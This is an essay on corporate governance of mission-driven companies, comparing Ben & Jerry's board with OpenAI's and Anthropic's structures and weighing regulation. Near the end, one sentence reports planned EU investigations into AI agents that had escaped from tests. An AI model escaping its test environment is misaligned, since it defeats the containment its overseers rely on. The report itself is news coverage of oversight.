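Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and gave it a progressive social mission. By 1999 the company's shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and the consumer goods group Unilever bought it the next year. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to let an 11-member board take charge of the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finances and operations and appointed the chief executive. Nine of the directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them.

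The arrangement worked for about twenty years, at least in public. By their own account, the directors stopped Unilever from closing a Vermont factory in 2008. In July 2021 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, decided not to renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who had sold the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. The directors objected to sales in the territories that Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law did not let Zinger sell in Israel while refusing to sell in those territories, so the only way to end the sales there was to leave Israel.

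Unilever soon lost almost $10 billion in market value, and at least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the whole business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew brand names. The directors had tried to end his licence, but he now owned the business indefinitely. The directors sued Unilever, settled and sued again. Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025, and their new parent, The Magnum Ice Cream Company, imposed a term limit that removed Mittal and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The former directors are contesting the new rules in court.

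Fried and Reiter see the same "double trouble" at OpenAI in November 2023 and predict that few other companies will protect guardians so completely from investors. Gioino (2026) points out in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Sutskever and Murati did not give guardians such complete protection at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI.

The harm to Unilever is hard to measure. The company published disappointing results at about the time of the boycott announcement, and the Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite for its chief executive's departure mentions a "GSK debacle" and an activist investor but not ice cream. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

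It is also unclear whether excessive power was the problem. Unilever could give Zinger the business because it had kept control of operations. OpenAI's directors had much fuller legal authority, but the employees and Microsoft had the practical power. Neither board could enforce its decision. If Ben & Jerry's directors had been able to stop the sales, they would have cost Unilever money and achieved their aim, and Fried and Reiter accept that one might then say the arrangement had worked as intended. The two cases show the danger of guardians overestimating their power more clearly than they show that strong guardians defeat their own missions.

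The paper's comparison with other companies is more helpful than its count of two failures among three. Foundations or trusts have long controlled the drug company Novo Nordisk and the chocolate maker Hershey, but Fried and Reiter explain that these companies' missions fit investors' interests closely. Bosch and Patagonia have mission-driven owners and no outside investors. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, raised enormous sums from investors to pursue a mission that might require them to give up huge profits.

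### Anthropic's "kill switch" after the listing

Fried and Reiter thought Anthropic's arrangement was safer than OpenAI's, mainly because a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could end the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a power they call a "kill switch". Fried told Gioino that the trustees could push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far", because they would not want investors to throw them out. He also said nobody had tested the arrangement.

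The paper appeared in May 2026, six months before the listing. It noted that the founders might be able to block the switch with their own shares, but predicted that an IPO would dilute those shares and make blocking it harder. Under the IPO terms, however, the founders' special share keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote no matter how many shares the company issues, and ending the trust now appears to require the consent of every founder. Investors can no longer remove the guardians by themselves, so the paper's main reason for preferring Anthropic is gone.

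Its conclusion may still hold for a different reason. The trust can seat only three of the seven directors without the founders' cooperation, and those directors must still consider shareholders' interests. Trustees who wanted to impose something like the Ben & Jerry's boycott could not get it through the board on their own, so the founders now restrain the trustees, as investors were supposed to.

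But the founders now somewhat resemble the guardians Fried and Reiter warn about. They can override investors on most matters, and investors cannot replace them. Once they have given away 80 percent of their equity, they will also own little of the company they control. Unlike those guardians, they run the business, and each would still hold about $4 billion of stock at the offer price, which is a good reason not to wreck it. Even so, investors are more exposed to the founders' idea of the mission than they were under the terms Fried and Reiter praised.

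### Employees, partners and rivals

The 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift* takes its title from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for the gradual loss of a company's social mission under market pressure and weak legal protection. *Amoral Drift* asks whether AI companies have been "solving for the wrong variable" by weakening shareholders. At OpenAI, a supplier and a workforce that the company could not replace reversed the board's decision without needing a shareholder vote.

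Anthropic has now taken about as much voting power from shareholders as a listed company can. It still owes suppliers tens of billions of dollars a year, pays its staff partly in stock and can lose customers to a better model within months. If the chapter is right, the most elaborate parts of Anthropic's structure protect its mission from shareholders, who threaten it least.

Common Wealth's *Dynamics of Corporate Governance Beyond Ownership in AI* takes the argument about partners further and describes OpenAI as "a Microsoft satellite since 2019". That description fits November 2023 better than later events. In 2025 OpenAI negotiated an end to Microsoft's exclusive position as its cloud supplier, which a satellite could hardly have done. A company with enough money to buy from several suppliers can stop depending on one, though it will still depend on computing power.

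Shareholders also matter more to this account than the chapter's question implies, because employees' stock is valuable only if outside investors will pay for it. Employees who defend the share price therefore defend investors' interests too, and taking away investors' votes would not remove this pressure. To reduce it, a company would have to change what employees gain from growth, for example by paying them more in cash, which would mean raising more capital. Anthropic's Class E stock, which gives employees votes largely according to what they have pledged to charity, is one attempt to address the same problem.

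A company's charter can do little about its rivals. Fried and Reiter predict that companies without guardians will quickly take any profitable opportunity that a company with guardians gives up. A structure could therefore work perfectly inside one company and still do the public little good.

### How long unusual structures last

Weiss (2026) calls these designs "aligned structuring", meaning that they distribute control and cash to put the public interest ahead of profit. In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, he considers whether policymakers should encourage other companies to adopt such structures, require them to, or step in when a company tries to weaken one it already has.

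His account of start-up finance gives reasons for caution. Start-ups raise money in stages, and at each stage investors can make their money conditional on the company giving safety a lower priority. Technology partners can use their influence in the same way, and a founder the company depends on can resist safety measures from inside. A structure therefore has to withstand a new negotiation every year or two. OpenAI's investors used this leverage in October 2024 to press for a new legal form.

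Fan and Nguyen examined the long-term viability of the structures at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. None of the three companies still has its original structure. xAI gave up its benefit status after about a year, OpenAI's capped-profit structure lasted six years, and the original rules for Anthropic's trust lasted three. But official intervention during a restructuring can leave a mission better protected than before. The two attorneys general obtained a rule in OpenAI's new charter that requires directors to ignore profit on safety matters, while the old structure relied on a nonprofit board whose powers had already failed in practice.

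Officials can intervene only if they find out, and xAI had dropped its benefit status more than a year before the press reported it. A law requiring public notice and official consent before a company drops its public purpose would close this gap, but it might also deter founders from adopting one.

Few companies do so now, as Idris reports in *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*. Encouragement would have to be very successful before the public could rely on it. The alternative is Weiss's harder option, compulsion. A government could require every frontier company to have a guardian, but it would then need rules on who may serve and what they must do, and would already be close to regulating the companies directly.

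### Does financial interest always win?

Lévesque compares the actions of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with their corporate structures at the time. The comparison is sensible because the three companies have similar missions but different legal forms, and OpenAI changed its form twice, so it can also be compared with itself. If structure had a strong effect, the companies should behave differently when their missions conflict with their financial interests. She finds instead that they all follow the market, "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest".

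Her comparison has the usual weaknesses of a small sample. OpenAI's size, staff and competitors changed along with its legal form, so nobody can isolate the effect of the form. Public records are also skewed towards broken promises, which make the news. Outsiders seldom hear about it when a director quietly persuades managers to wait a month.

It is also hard to decide what would count against her, because almost any cautious decision can look like good business, since caution protects a brand and attracts staff. A fair test would be whether the managers expected to lose money when they made the decision, not whether it later paid off.

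Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms in February 2026 probably passes that test, because its managers knowingly turned down a powerful customer. One such case is enough to refute a claim about "any tensions". But the refusal may have had nothing to do with corporate structure, so it does not refute her more modest conclusion that structure alone cannot make a company follow its mission.

Two legal commentaries disagree about whether corporate structure can protect a mission. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* argues that Anthropic's governance left it less room to present commercial expansion as part of its mission. An analysis on LexBlog points out that OpenAI had the more elaborate mission governance but did not visibly resist the government, while Anthropic had a less elaborate structure and a leader who was willing to accept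 the consequences of resisting. LexBlog's argument is stronger. If structure had been decisive, OpenAI should have been the company that refused, and no public account describes Anthropic's board or trust as having a role in the decision. The LexBlog analysis adds that even a stricter law on public benefit corporations would miss steady commercial pressure, because that pressure may never produce a single decision for a board to review.

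Lévesque attributes the pattern to the cost of AI, which forces companies to raise money from investors repeatedly. That pressure varies more than her conclusion implies. OpenAI lost $1.34 for every dollar of revenue in 2024. Anthropic's operating loss in the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion, or about 4 cents per dollar. A company close to breaking even can refuse an investor more easily, though Anthropic's long contracts with suppliers reduce some of that freedom.

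In *Coming Soon*, a summary of the study, Lévesque (2026) expects stock market listings to weaken missions further but also to create new opportunities for shareholder activism. At Anthropic, activists cannot win a general vote that the founders oppose, but they can use the stricter disclosure rules for listed companies, because a company that misleads investors about its safety practices can face a lawsuit regardless of who controls the votes.

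Some critics think the structures do harm. Basis Point Insight's *AI's Corporate Shell Game Must End* calls public benefit status a form of "ethics-washing" that helps companies avoid closer oversight. Its example is xAI, which it describes as a public benefit corporation, although xAI had given up that status by the time the article appeared. The mistake somewhat supports the argument, because it shows that xAI was still seen as a public benefit corporation after it had dropped the legal duty. It is harder to show that regulators were more lenient with any company because of its legal form, and OpenAI's nonprofit origins brought it more official supervision than its rivals had.

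### The case for predictable control

The arguments so far concern whether a structure can make a company give up money. Structure also determines who will be in charge of the company in five or ten years, and many people besides the founders have reason to care about that.

Suppose, for example, that a bank lends an AI company $10 billion for data centres and sees a 2 percent chance each year of a fight over control that would cost the bank half the loan. Its expected loss is 1 percent of the loan a year, so it will want about $100 million a year in extra interest. A company whose control is settled can avoid paying this. Some of Anthropic's commitments run to 2045, and suppliers who build for a customer over such a long period want to know that its next board will not cancel the plan.

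Customers and employees make similar judgments, though less formally. A hospital that builds its records system on one company's model does not want that company to collapse suddenly, and OpenAI's customers began calling its competitors within days of Altman's dismissal. A researcher who accepts a job because of a company's safety policy needs that policy to remain in place while they work there.

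A mission needs continuity even more than a business does. A promise to withhold a dangerous model in 2030 is worth little if an activist investor can replace the board in 2029. Founders with secure control can make such a promise and resist pressure to break it. Replaceable directors may be equally sincere, but they cannot guarantee that their successors will keep the promise. Whitehead is mostly critical of founder control in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, but grants that this argument has some merit. Most of the banks that failed in the global financial crisis had met the formal criteria for good governance, and short-term market pressure can hold back innovation.

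Leaders with enough control to keep a promise usually have enough control to break it. The same founders ran Anthropic when it promised to pause in 2023 and when it withdrew the promise in 2026. Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout the period when it changed its policy on open weights, and Musk controlled xAI when it dropped its public benefit status. Their secure control did not keep the companies' policies in place. To protect a policy, a company needs a rule that its managers cannot change without someone else's agreement, such as the OpenAI Foundation's right to approve any change to the company's stated mission. That right is a weaker safeguard because most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

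### People nobody can correct

Secure control also protects the people who hold it when they are wrong. Suppose the people in control of a company have a 3 percent chance each year of starting to make serious mistakes about its mission. Investors might accept that risk for one year, but over twenty years the chance rises to 46 percent. Ben & Jerry's directors caused no public crisis for two decades. By the time they did, Mittal was chair and the board had a cause that the founders had not written into the mission. Fried told Gioino that a governance arrangement "has to work for the long term", under successors who may be less congenial than the people now in charge.

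Whitehead describes how recent listings have made correction harder. After a Delaware court struck down his pay at Tesla, a ruling later overturned on appeal, Musk moved SpaceX to Texas, whose business court is friendlier to directors. Nasdaq changed its rules so that a very large, newly listed company can join its main index after 15 trading days instead of three months. Funds that track the index then have to buy the shares almost at once, regardless of the company's governance. Investors who might have demanded better terms for their money lose much of their bargaining power.

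The question is therefore who should be able to remove the people in control, and every candidate has a bias. Investors will tend to remove them for being too cautious, and employees may do the same when their shares are at stake. Fried and Reiter's supermajority is a reasonable compromise when a company's mistakes would mainly harm its investors, because it allows removal only if a large majority of them agree. But it gives no vote to most of the people at risk if those mistakes could harm everyone else.

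Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop it in time, with something to lose if they fail to act. As a practical test, they want companies to name who can stop a system and state whether those people have ever used or tested that power. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the power on paper, but there is no public record of the committee using it. Anthropic's trust can ask questions and replace some directors, but can itself halt a model only in narrow circumstances.

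### Outside regulation

Toner and McCauley, both former members of OpenAI's board, argued in The Economist in May 2024 that if any company could have governed itself safely, it would have been OpenAI, and that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. They wanted governments to start building effective rules at once. Even if they generalised from a single company and from a dismissal that their own board handled badly, their conclusion does not depend on that episode. Directors of a public benefit corporation are allowed to put safety first but seldom have to, and the company's rivals may have no directors with that freedom.

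The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. In the invented example of two rivals deciding whether to pause, a company that paused alone ended up $3 billion worse off than if it had continued, so the fine would not be enough to make it pause, though losing the European market might be. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from tests. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption covers such testing.

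The United States has no comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026 by Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three proposals before Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and all would leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

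Liability of that kind would change what directors can do even at an ordinary corporation. If a faulty model could cost the company $5 billion in damages, a director could justify three more months of testing as protection for shareholders, without appealing to a public mission. Regulation would also bind Meta and SpaceX, which have no guardian, and so reduce the advantage they gain when a more careful company waits. A regulator still depends on people inside the company to report problems early and accurately. Guardians with access to managers and documents could help with that, so it is better to combine the two approaches than to choose between them.

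Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that companies can act before a law requires it. They studied fifty older safeguards, from football referees to banking supervision, and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted on its own. In their plan, a company would first publish who has the power to stop a system and how long its checks take. A contract would later give an outsider the power to stop the system, and a law would make the arrangement permanent. The first step takes little effort, but they admit that publishing a name achieves nothing if nobody can act on it.

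Relying on the state has its own problems. Toner and McCauley warned that companies might capture the regulator or obtain rules that keep smaller competitors out. There is some reason to worry. The Next Web reported in October that a confidential bill Anthropic circulated in Congress would have let the government block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials also struggle to keep up with the technology, and models spread beyond the countries where those officials have authority.

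The pressure may also come from a government. The defence department wanted Anthropic to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and LexBlog's analysis notes that no private structure can withstand a state determined to compel a company. A safety regulator in the same government might find it awkward to defend a company for refusing.

Public ownership could give the government a financial conflict of interest. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake. He favours small non-voting stakes, whose returns could go into a separate public fund so that citizens share in the gains. The Open Markets Institute's *The Corner Newsletter* (2026) calls government stakes in AI companies fundamentally unworkable. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, 5 percent would be worth about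 $43 billion. A government that ordered OpenAI to withdraw its best model would reduce the value of its own shares, much as the OpenAI Foundation would if it gave the same order.
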